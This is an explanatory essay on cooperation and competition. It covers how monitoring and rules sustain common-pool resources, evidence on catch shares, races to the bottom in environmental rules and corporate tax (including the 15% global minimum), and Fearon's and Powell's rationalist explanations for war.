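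The formula assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. If it takes them three years, the cheat collects *T* three times, and the new threshold is the cube root of the old one. It rises from 0.33 to 0.69 when *T* is 4, and from 0.75 to 0.91 when *T* is 9. Good monitoring therefore lets less patient users cooperate.

Monitoring takes time and benefits everyone, so each user would rather leave it to somebody else. Ostrom found that good rules can remove nearly all of this burden. In Valencia, the farmer next in line for irrigation water waits nearby, so neither farmer can take extra time without the other seeing. In some Japanese villages, the guards of the common land could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. People who monitor also learn whether others are obeying the rules, and so whether they can safely keep obeying themselves.

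In the formula, a single breach ends cooperation, but the real groups were more forgiving. A guard in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, some of them heads of leading families, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village made them give money to the school. A harsher penalty might have turned people who normally obeyed the rules against the system, while no penalty would have suggested that the rules no longer mattered.

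As the boat-day example showed, larger groups need more patient members, and they find it harder to notice what each member does. For this reason the economist Mancur Olson, as Ostrom reads him, defined a group of intermediate size by how noticeable each person's actions are rather than by a number of members. Good monitoring can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of size.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) models a group so large that no member can save the resource by acting alone. Purely selfish users then overexploit it, but real users often don't. The paper tries to explain this restraint by modeling users who are partly altruistic, and groups in which some members cooperate fully and others not at all. Unselfishness may not be the whole explanation, because the villages in Ostrom's book also had rules that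 made cheating unprofitable or hard to hide.

*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by the government. The farmers' systems were in better repair, supplied more water and produced more food, even after Lam allowed for differences in terrain and size. Who governed a system explained more of the difference than the number of farmers did. Nobody assigned the systems at random, so the government may still have ended up with the places where farmers found it hardest to organise.

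Users also have to decide that rules are worth the trouble. Ostrom compares what each user expects to gain from new rules with the burden of negotiating them, changing habits and, later, policing. They seldom see enough to gain until the resource is visibly scarce, and if it declines quickly they may act too late.

### Do the design principles hold up?

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies on how well they supported Ostrom's design principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, while nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from argument rather than fieldwork.

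They also examined 77 individual cases, asking whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case counted in favour of a principle if both answers were yes or both were no. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link between the principle and success was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for seven of the eight, and only at the 10% level for the principle about layers.

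The three reviewers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and relied partly on a library there. To guard against bias, they had two people score each study and took the lower score when the two disagreed. Studies that set out to test the principles were also no more favorable to them than studies that never mentioned them. But a correlation across case studies cannot show that the rules caused the success. A community that trusts its members and depends on a resource that is easy to watch may be better able both to write good rules and to protect the resource.

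### Catch shares

Catch shares are a different remedy. Under the most common kind, the individual transferable quota, scientists set a total catch for the year and each fisher owns a percentage of it, which he can sell. If the government sets only the total, every crew races to catch as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit. A fisher who owns 2% of the total has no need to race. He also has a reason to support lower limits, because his share is worth more when the stock is healthy.

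Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, used records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 to compare the 121 that had adopted catch-share quotas with the rest. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, the proportion that had collapsed was about half as high among the quota fisheries as among the others.

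Quota fisheries were concentrated in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and may have been in better condition to begin with, so the researchers matched them with similar fisheries from the same ecosystem, genus or species. The quota fisheries were still about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. Each further year under quotas lowered the risk by about another half point, enough to cancel the rising trend in collapses elsewhere. Comparing each fishery with itself before and after it adopted quotas suggested even larger benefits.

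The study measured collapse from catches because no worldwide record of fish populations existed. A strict quota could therefore look like a collapse, as in Salenius's data, so the study probably understated the benefits. A harder problem is that the reform introduces a share of the catch, a scientific limit and the policing of both all at once. The comparison group included fisheries with no effective limit, so the results don't show whether ownership or an enforced limit produced most of the benefit. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) stood by the main result but acknowledged that later studies both "reinforce and challenge" it.

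The researchers also estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, 9% would have been in collapse by 2003, instead of about 27%. The estimate extends the experience of about 1% of fisheries to the other 99%, many of them in countries that could not have enforced a quota. Catch shares also need someone to set the limit and punish poachers, so they support private rights backed by a government more than self-government.

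### Why the same rule works in one place and fails in another

*Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) models a government that limits how long each fisher may fish and takes away the right to fish from anyone it catches cheating. As in the repeated game, cheating brings a gain now but puts later income at risk. A fisher with a very small allowance has little to lose and much to gain from cheating, so the government must allow everyone a minimum amount of fishing time. That minimum can be lower if the government is better at catching cheats.

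Copeland and Taylor call the ability to deter cheating "enforcement power". It equals 1 plus the ratio of the yearly rate at which the government catches a cheat to the rate at which fishers discount the future. The government cannot restrict fishers to less than 1/(enforcement power) of their full effort.

Three hypothetical countries have identical fish stocks and fleets, and differ only in how soon they catch a cheat. Each fleet, working full time, would apply four times the effort that would wipe out the stock. The stock can grow by up to 20% a year. Fishers discount the future by 10% a year, half from impatience and half from the chance that they will die, while the government discounts it by 5%. Given these rates, when fish are very valuable, the best level of fishing is about 63% of the effort that would wipe out the stock.

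| Average time to catch a cheat | Enforcement power | Lowest fishing effort the government can enforce (1 = wipes out the stock) | Result when fish are very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 | 1.33 | Open access |
| 2.5 years | 5 | 0.80 | Some control, but too much fishing |
| About 1 year | 10 | 0.40 | The best level of fishing |

Copeland and Taylor call these three kinds of country Hardin, Ostrom and Clark economies, the last after the mathematician Colin Clark. All three have a government in charge, so an "Ostrom economy" is not a self-governing village. Slower-growing fish, a larger population or better boats could also push a country from the bottom row towards the top. If fishing technology keeps improving and monitoring does not, every country ends up in the top row.

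In the model, all three countries have open access when fish are cheap, because a fisher who earns nothing extra from a licence does not fear losing it. Surprisingly, a rise in price, perhaps from opening up to trade, can bring the fishery under control in the lower two rows by making the licence worth keeping. In the top row, it only attracts more fishing.

Two shellfish in British Columbia illustrate how the ease of poaching affects whether quotas work. In the late 1970s, export demand and better equipment put pressure on the geoduck, a large burrowing clam, and the abalone. The authorities introduced individual quotas for each. Geoducks live as deep as 300 feet, and divers need air hoses and high-pressure water to dig them out, so poaching is difficult. The industry also helped pay for monitoring, and the fishery did well. Abalone live in shallow water along remote coasts, where almost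 anyone can take them. Poaching continued, the stock collapsed, and the fishery closed in 1990.

Countries differ in the same way. New Zealand has used tradable quotas to protect its fish and earn a profit. When Russia tried auctioning quotas in its Far East from 2001 to 2003, illegal fishing increased significantly, and researchers largely blamed weak monitoring. These examples fit the model, but Copeland and Taylor chose them as illustrations and did not measure enforcement power in each place. The model also assumes that the government wants to protect the resource, but the Newfoundland quotas show that governments sometimes put other concerns first.

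### From villages to states

Some of this applies to states. They can inspect each other's catches, answer small breaches with small penalties and take turns. There are fewer than 200 of them, so the actions of a large one are easy to notice. States also last much longer than fishers, although a government facing an election may care little about the catch ten years from now.

Boundaries around a shared resource are harder to settle between states than within a village. The Swiss village of Törbel could refuse newcomers access to its pasture, which stayed in one place. Mackerel move between national waters, and Iceland and the Faroe Islands claimed bigger shares of the catch when more of the fish entered theirs. States are also harder to expel than villagers. A Japanese village could banish a persistent offender, but no state can cancel another's licence to fish the high seas.

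Ostrom's villages also had governments above them. Törbel's association operated within a canton and a country that recognised its rules, and larger authorities can supply scientific information, hear disputes and back up local penalties. States have no such authority above them, so villages without this support are a better guide to how states behave. In parts of Switzerland where several villages shared a summer pasture without common rules, overgrazing was one result.

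To keep an agreement, a state must also control its own people. The users in Törbel could promise to limit their herds because they owned them, but a government that signs a fishing agreement makes promises on behalf of thousands of boats. If it takes five years to catch a cheat, it could sign in good faith and still be unable to keep the agreement.

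## Do governments that compete for firms lower their standards?

Firms can move between countries and take their jobs, investment and profits with them, so governments adjust their rules and taxes to attract or keep firms. Social scientists call this regulatory competition. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, this competition will lower standards. Tax rates on company profits have fallen much as predicted, but environmental rules in rich countries have mostly become stricter, although competition may have slowed the tightening.

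### How a race would start

A race to the bottom begins with capital that can move. Investors compare what a factory would earn in different places after taxes and the cost of obeying the rules. A government that loses the factory loses tax revenue and jobs, so one government cuts its tax rate or relaxes a rule. Firms move there or threaten to, and rival governments match the change. Firms then have no reason to move, and every government is left with the lower tax or weaker rule.

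In a simple example, two countries each have 100 in company profits and tax them at 30%, so each collects 30. Either can cut its rate to 20%. If both cut, no profits move and each collects 20. If only one cuts, some of the other's profits move to it. The other country would collect more by matching the cut if it would otherwise lose more than a third of the profits it taxes.

| Profits that move | Revenue of the country that cuts | Revenue of the other country |
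|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 40 | 28 | 18 |
| 60 | 32 | 12 |

If 60 moves, each country gains by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut and end up with 20, as in the prisoner's dilemma over fish. If 20 moves, neither gains by cutting, even in response to a cut. If 40 moves, neither gains by cutting first, but each would follow the other's cut because it would then collect 20 instead of 18. This last case is a stag hunt, and a credible promise not to cut first would be enough to keep both rates at 30%.

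Small countries gain more easily from tax cuts. A country with only 10 in profits collects 3 at a rate of 30%. If it cuts the rate to 20%, it collects more as long as it attracts more than 5 in profits from abroad. A neighbour that also taxes at 30% and has 100 in profits would lose 1.5 in revenue if 5 left, but matching the cut would cost it 10. The neighbour would do better to keep its rate, so a tax haven can prosper without setting off a race.

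Governments may also respond to threats that firms would never carry out. Zarsky (1998), in *Stuck In the Mud?*, argues that fear of losing business can paralyse environmental policy even when the real change in costs is negligible. In 1892, for example, New York's governor could not be sure that General Electric would have gone to New Jersey.

### Can competition produce good standards?

In 1988 the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published a model in which competing communities choose the environmental standards that suit their residents best. In the model, capital moves freely and earns the same return everywhere, while workers stay put. When a community tightens its pollution standard, its firms become less profitable and some capital leaves. Workers then have less equipment to work with, so their wages fall. Capital owners lose nothing because they can invest elsewhere. The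 residents therefore bear the whole cost of the stricter standard and get the whole benefit, cleaner air.

Suppose that removing another tonne of pollution would cost the residents 40 in wages and that the cleaner air is worth 50 to them. They will remove it, and they will keep tightening their rules until removing the next tonne would cost as much as the cleaner air is worth. A neighbour's looser rules give them no reason to stop sooner. A poorer community might stop sooner because it needs the wages more, but nobody outside it would be worse off.

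The result changes if the community taxes capital. Suppose the capital that leaves would have yielded 15 in local tax. Removing the tonne now costs the residents 55, so they leave the pollution in the air. The 15 is a loss to the community but not to the country, because the capital will be taxed wherever it goes. Oates and Schwab recognised that communities in this position set their standards too low. Most governments tax capital, so this exception covers many cases.

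In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz used such models to attack the usual case for federal environmental standards in the United States. He argued that competition between states serves people's preferences much as competition between firms does. He also argued that a federal minimum standard for pollution would not end the competition, because states could offer lower taxes or laxer workplace rules instead.

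Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, accepts that these arguments are powerful if their assumptions hold, but disputes three of those assumptions. The models suppose that officials can work out the full costs and benefits of every rule immediately and at no expense. But much of what environmental law protects has no market price, so the loss from a closed factory is easier to measure than the loss from a damaged wetland. The models also suppose that pollution stays in the state that produces it, which is often untrue, as the international rivers in Sigman's study show. Finally, they suppose that officials do what citizens want, whereas Swire expects them to protect the environment less than citizens would like.

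Poor measurement and unresponsive officials would be problems even in a state with no rivals. If they are the main problems, a federal minimum helps only where national politicians do better than state ones. Swire notes that the idea that national politicians would do better seemed persuasive around 1970, when many people thought the states had failed on the environment, but less so after Republicans, who wanted fewer environmental restrictions, won both houses of Congress in 1994.

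Swire also describes cases outside pollution control. Early in the twentieth century, northern states were slow to restrict child labour because they feared that factories would move south, where the law still allowed it. Congress set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Competition can also make rules too strict. When every town refuses to host a waste site, the country may end up without one, even if one would do more good than harm overall.

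### When strict rules spread

Holzinger, in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, varies four conditions to see how they affect environmental competition: how much countries differ in their preferences for environmental protection, how much they differ in market share, the type of standard, and the trade rules in force. Some combinations lead to a race to the top, some lead to a race to the bottom, and in others the countries' rules do not converge.

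The type of standard matters because some rules apply to a product and others to the way a factory makes it. Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and later let other states adopt them. A car maker in Tennessee or Japan had to meet those limits to sell in California, so it could not avoid them by moving its factory. Once makers had designed cleaner cars for such a large market, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995).

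A limit on factory smoke, by contrast, raises costs for factories inside the border, while foreign competitors can still sell there without meeting it. When Zarsky wrote, the World Trade Organization did not let countries impose their rules about production methods on imports. Zarsky therefore expected product standards in developing countries to move towards those of the rich countries that buy their exports. Production standards would move towards those of other developing countries competing for the same factories, at least in the short term. The EU has since tried to close part of the gap between domestic and foreign producers with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods such as steel.

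Swire objects that Vogel's analysis covers only a small part of environmental law. Many rules on air, water and waste apply to production, and for these a large market gives a government much less leverage.

### What has happened to environmental rules?

If states are racing to the bottom, each should loosen its enforcement when a rival is laxer but do little when a rival is stricter. The political scientist David Konisky tested this in 2007 with yearly records of how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States responded to the enforcement of the states they competed with for investment, but they did not respond more strongly to laxer rivals than to stricter ones.

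Neal Woods's 2006 study of surface-mining rules did find the one-sided pattern. States adjusted their enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors, but not when they were laxer. The two studies' results may differ because mining differs from other industries. Both studies cover enforcement under federal minimum standards, so neither shows how far states would lower their standards without a federal minimum.

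Researchers have also studied whether dirty industry moves to places with lax rules, which economists call pollution havens. According to Zarsky, early studies generally found no effect of lax rules on where firms invest. The usual explanation was that most industries spend very little on complying with environmental rules. Zarsky replied that these costs may be low because the rules are weak everywhere, which would give firms little reason to move.

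Later studies found larger effects by following the same industries or places over time. The economist Michael Greenstone compared American counties that met national air standards with counties that failed them, where polluting plants face tighter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output in polluting industries relative to the others. These figures don't measure national losses, because if a plant moved from a strict county to a lax one, the comparison counted its jobs twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

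Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) looked for the same effect across borders, in trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Among 130 manufacturing industries, those whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. For the 20 industries hit hardest, the effect of the rules amounted to more than half of the growth in trade. Levinson and Taylor also explained that earlier studies could miss this effect because places with many polluters often have strict rules as a result, so a simple comparison can make strict rules look harmless to industry.

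Some dirty industry does move, at least in the sectors with the highest costs. But a race to the bottom also requires governments to respond by loosening their rules, and American experience suggests that they mostly have not. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. Stricter regulation explained most of the fall, and shifts in trade explained little.

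In a 2008 study, Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer looked for a race to the bottom in environmental policy across 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000. They tested whether pairs of countries that competed more closely in trade developed more similar policies. Policies converged a great deal, but trade competition did not seem to be a reason. The main causes were international agreements and EU law, followed by the exchange of ideas between governments. The study provides little evidence about developing countries, where Zarsky expects weaker production standards, and its data end before China became the world's largest exporter.

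Zarsky's own claim, that competition keeps environmental policy "stuck in the mud" instead of pushing it backwards, is harder to test. In this view, each government avoids costly measures that its main competitors have not taken, so standards rise slowly and roughly together. To measure the delay, researchers would need to know how strict the rules would have become without competition. The convergence study fits Zarsky's account as well as it fits a more optimistic one, because countries that improve their rules through joint agreements avoid the cost of moving alone.

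The recent loosening in the European Union looks more like a race, because officials have justified it by the need to compete. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of the companies that had to publish sustainability reports. In December the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to narrow a 2024 law that makes companies check their supply chains for environmental and human-rights harm, raising its thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion.

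These changes move the EU's standards back towards those of its rivals but not below them, so Zarsky's account fits them better than a race to the bottom does. They mainly reduce duties to report and investigate, and leave limits on pollution in place. Firms that might leave were also not the only source of pressure. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU promised to try to prevent the two laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade.

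The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to relax the EU's 2035 limit on emissions from new cars, from a 100% cut to 90%, fits the race-to-the-bottom argument even less well. The limit is a product rule, like California's, so foreign makers would have had to meet it too. European manufacturers were worried about Chinese rivals, which were ahead in electric cars and could have met the stricter limit more easily. A lower standard protects European manufacturers in their home market, but it does not stop factories from moving to places with looser rules.

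### The fall in company tax

The race-to-the-bottom argument fits company tax better. A multinational can move its profits without moving a factory. It can have its German branch pay a high price for something it buys from its Irish branch, interest on a loan from its Luxembourg branch, or royalties to a Bermuda subsidiary that owns its patents. Governments can also compare tax rates more easily than the strictness of environmental enforcement.

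The average statutory corporate tax rate (the rate written in law) fell from 49% to 24% between 1985 and 2018, according to Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman's *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022), which names tax competition as one reason. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers a broader set of countries. Its average fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, then stayed about level, at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

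Tørsløv and colleagues also estimated how much profit companies book in tax havens for tax reasons. They compared the profits that foreign and local firms reported per dollar of wages. In most countries foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones, but in Ireland foreign firms reported about $8 of profit per dollar of wages, while local firms reported about 50 cents. Assuming that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, the researchers estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion to havens in 2015, or 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries.

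Foreign firms might be more profitable for genuine reasons, such as better machinery, but differences in capital explained at most a tenth of the gap. A separate estimate from cross-border payments of royalties, fees and interest gave a similar total. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, criticised an earlier version of the study for confusing tax competition between developed countries with tax evasion. It compared this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida as if they were hiding income in the Cayman Islands. The distinction matters less for the race argument than for deciding whether companies did anything wrong, because legal shifting also gives governments a reason to cut their rates.

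Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the share of multinationals' foreign profits shifted to tax havens rose from 4% in 1975 to 34% in 2023, although the figures before 2015 rest on extra assumptions. The share peaked just before the United States cut its federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2018, and American companies account for the whole decline since then. Gidron and colleagues take the decline as a sign that measures against profit shifting have had some effect. The American tax cut may also have contributed by leaving companies with less to gain from havens, in which case competition to lower taxes caused part of the decline.

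Governments lose about 8% of their corporate tax revenue to this shifting of profits to tax havens, and high-tax countries lost 9% in 2015. A high-tax country that collects 100 would collect 109 if no profits were shifted. If it cut its rate by a tenth and all the shifted profits came back, it would collect only 98. Havens alone therefore give a large country little reason to halve its rate. Competition with other large countries for factories and headquarters is a more plausible motive, along with the belief that lower taxes encourage growth. Shifting might have been much greater, though, if rates had stayed at 49%.

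Company tax revenue has not collapsed. It averaged 3.5% of GDP in 2023, and in low-income countries it rose from 0.8% in 2000 to 3.1%, according to the OECD. But company profits grew from 14% of the world's income in 1975 to 20% in 2023, and Gidron and colleagues calculate that governments now collect about a third less from each dollar of profit than they did in 1975.

### The 15% minimum

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue above €750 million. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The group owes a top-up tax of up to 10%, or €10 million. The haven can collect this itself. If it does not, Germany can, and if Germany does not, other countries where the group operates can. The top-up tax excludes a routine return on the group's payroll and physical assets in the haven,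 so profit from real activity there can still be taxed at the lower rate.

The top-up reverses a haven's incentive to keep its rate low. The group pays 15% on most of its profit in any case, so a haven with a lower rate lets another government collect the difference. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls. Ireland's deputy prime minister expects the minimum tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

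Many countries that backed the agreement have not put it into law. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) examined 218 tax systems in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* and found that 33 had all three collection rules by 2026 and 155 had none. China, India and the United States had taken no substantive steps towards adopting them.

On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the negotiating group agreed on a "side by side" arrangement, set out in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025). From 2026, groups with American parent companies are exempt from top-up taxes that their home country or third countries would collect, but not from a domestic top-up tax that a haven collects itself. The exemption does not apply to 2024 and 2025, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Wopke Hoekstra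 (2026), answering for the European Commission, stressed that American companies in the EU still have to pay the domestic minimum taxes there.

The United States has a minimum tax of 14%, but it applies to the average rate a company pays abroad (Bruegel, *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?*, 2026). An American company could earn $100 million in a place with no tax and $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%, pay 14% on average, and owe no American minimum tax. A German group with the same profits would owe up to $15 million on the untaxed $100 million. The exemption therefore matters most in places without a domestic top-up, such as the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

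The exemption came from a threat of retaliation rather than competition for firms. Congress had drafted a heavy tax on income flowing from the United States to countries that applied the third-country rule to American companies, and suspended the plan after France and Germany gave way in June 2025. Bruegel points out that the EU's market is large enough that it could have applied the rule anyway. In April 2026 a European Parliament committee complained that the exemption puts European companies at a disadvantage (Olivo, 2026, *EU Panel Seeks Fixes For 'Imbalances' From Pillar 2 Carveout*). That complaint could be used to argue for weakening the European rules too.

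The agreement may have helped to hold rates up. Koch and colleagues give these average statutory rates:

| Group | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 24.7% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| G7 countries | 31.5% | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| Countries outside the OECD | 22.9% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| Tax havens | 13.5% | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Rates rose in every group after 2021, but the OECD's broader average had stopped falling by 2020, before the deal. Governments also needed money after the pandemic. Some low-tax countries, such as Ireland with its 12.5% rate, kept their general rates and added a top-up for large corporate groups.

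Revesz's prediction that competition would move to another area has proved more accurate than the hope that a minimum tax would end it. The minimum-tax rules count a credit that the government would pay out in cash as extra income, not as a tax cut. Suppose a company earns 100, pays 15 in tax and receives such a credit of 5. Its tax is then 15 on income of 105, so it owes a top-up of only 0.75 and keeps 4.25 of the credit. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the company's rate would fall to 10% and it would owe the 5 back as a top-up. Singapore has redesigned its credits to qualify as income, and Bermuda introduced new ones alongside its 15% tax.

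The January package added tax breaks that do not lower a company's calculated rate, capped at 5.5% of payroll or depreciation, or 1% of its physical assets. A company has to employ people or own equipment to use them, so they do little for profits that exist only on paper. Bruegel's *How global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives* describes this as a significant change in the amount and design of the relief that governments can offer. Poorer countries, many of which cannot afford cash credits, may face renewed pressure to give tax breaks that the original minimum would have cancelled. The package also commits its members to a review in 2029, according to the Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026).

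## Why would rational states fight, and do arms races make war likelier?

Governments that compete by cutting taxes or loosening pollution rules can lose revenue or clean air. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, similar pressure also makes states arm and then fight. But competition only explains why two states want the same thing. Fighting destroys part of what they want, so it is not obvious why they don't divide it instead.

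### The puzzle of war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the best-known statement of this puzzle. Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. On average, war gives A 60 − 10 = 50 and B 40 − 10 = 30. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These splits form the bargaining range.

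More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be what war costs A and B as fractions of the prize. The range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. A stronger A would get a better deal, but the range exists as long as war costs something. If the costs stay the same, the range is a smaller fraction of a more valuable prize. If the territory were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed at 10 each, A would have to receive between 590 and 610, which leaves much less room for error.

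Many explanations of war leave this puzzle unsolved. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that wars occur because states have no government above them to prevent war. Fearon replies that the lack of such a government does not prevent states from making a deal either. An arms race does not solve the puzzle by itself, because two heavily armed states still lose by fighting.

The result assumes that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders do not prefer a gamble for all of it to a guaranteed share. The model also treats each state as a single person who bears the costs of war. If A's leader gained 25 from the war itself, perhaps by staying in power, and the soldiers bore the costs, the leader would want at least 85, but B would concede at most 70. Fearon thinks such motives matter a great deal but sets them aside to find out whether states would fight without them.

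### Hidden information

Two states may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.65, A wants at least 50 and B at least 55, which together is more than there is to share.

Rational leaders with the same facts should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so Fearon attributes disagreement to something one side knows and the other doesn't. Sharing that information may not settle the disagreement, because each side can gain by exaggerating.

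Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, as before, and war would cost it 10. War would cost B either 10 or 35. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. B would settle for 30 in the first case and 5 in the second. If A demands 70, B accepts in both cases. If A demands 95, B accepts when its costs are high and fights when they are low, so A averages (95 + 50)/2 = 72.5. A therefore does better by demanding 95 and taking an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because A knows B would say the same if they were high.

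The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits this explanation fairly well. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not expect Japan to dare to attack. Russia would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and if Japan had explained its war plan in detail, it would have helped Russia defeat it.

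During the July 1914 crisis, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, may therefore have realised only late in the crisis that he needed to warn Germany more strongly. By then Austria and Germany had taken steps that were hard to reverse.

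Fearon also notes a weakness in this explanation. If hidden military strength often mattered, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis should have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which they did, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing the other side was to fight.

As Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uncertainty about an opponent's strength and determination also has difficulty accounting for long wars, because each side usually knows a good deal about both after a few years of fighting. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In the 1930s, better information made war more likely. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession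 would satisfy him.

Hidden information also does not predict which disputes will become wars, because states have secrets in every crisis and most crises end without a war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

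Two states can also fight when neither is hiding anything. One cause is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain after the bargain stops serving its interests.

Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake this year and another 100 next year, and a war this year would settle both. D, a declining state, has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against its rising rival, R, this year but only a 0.1 chance next year. Each side loses 10 in a war, whenever it happens.

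If D fights now, it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110, and R expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. Both would prefer to split the 200 peacefully, with 120 for D and 80 for R. But R can hand over at most 100 this year, so D would have to receive the other 20 next year. By then D would expect nothing from a war, because 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. If R makes the offer next year, it will offer nothing, and D will have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to D, less than the 110 it expects from war, so D attacks now.

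The fall in D's strength has to be large to cause war. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.3, it could expect 20 from a war next year, and R would have to offer it that much. Peace could then bring D up to 120, and the two could agree. With these numbers, peace is possible as long as D's chance next year is at least 0.2. In Powell's models of preventive wars, coups and civil wars, bargaining likewise fails when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting.

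In this example, D attacks to avoid having to accept poor peace terms later, not because it fears that R will attack. Fearon applies this to Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, which would have let Russia pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

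Land can create the same problem, because some territory makes its owner stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland from the Finns, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands were not worth a war in themselves, but the Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more. The two countries then fought the Winter War.

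Some writers add a third obstacle, stakes that cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy place. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell argues that it is really a commitment problem. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning an indivisible prize worth 100 in a war, the two states could draw lots with the same odds. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 10 more to each than the war. They fight instead because the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize.

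Powell also shows how the cost of weapons can make peace unattractive. Suppose each state has to spend 3 every year to deter the other, and values each year's spending at 0.9 of the previous year's. The total cost of deterrence to each is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If the whole prize is worth 100, an armed peace leaves 40 for the two to share. A war costs 20 in total. If the winner could disarm afterwards, A would expect 50 from war and B 30, and no division of 40 can give them that much. They would do better to disarm together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm. An arms race could therefore lead to war without fear or anger, because it costs too much to continue.

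### When is the security dilemma mild?

The security dilemma, in which one state's arms frighten its neighbours, is more severe in some situations than in others. Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

Ease of attack matters in two ways, the first of which is its effect on military spending. Suppose a state spends an extra 100 on its forces. If defence is easier than attack, its neighbour might restore its security by spending 50. The first state might respond with 25 and the neighbour with 12.5, so the increases soon become negligible. If attack is easier, the neighbour might need to spend 150 and the first state 225 in response, so the race speeds up.

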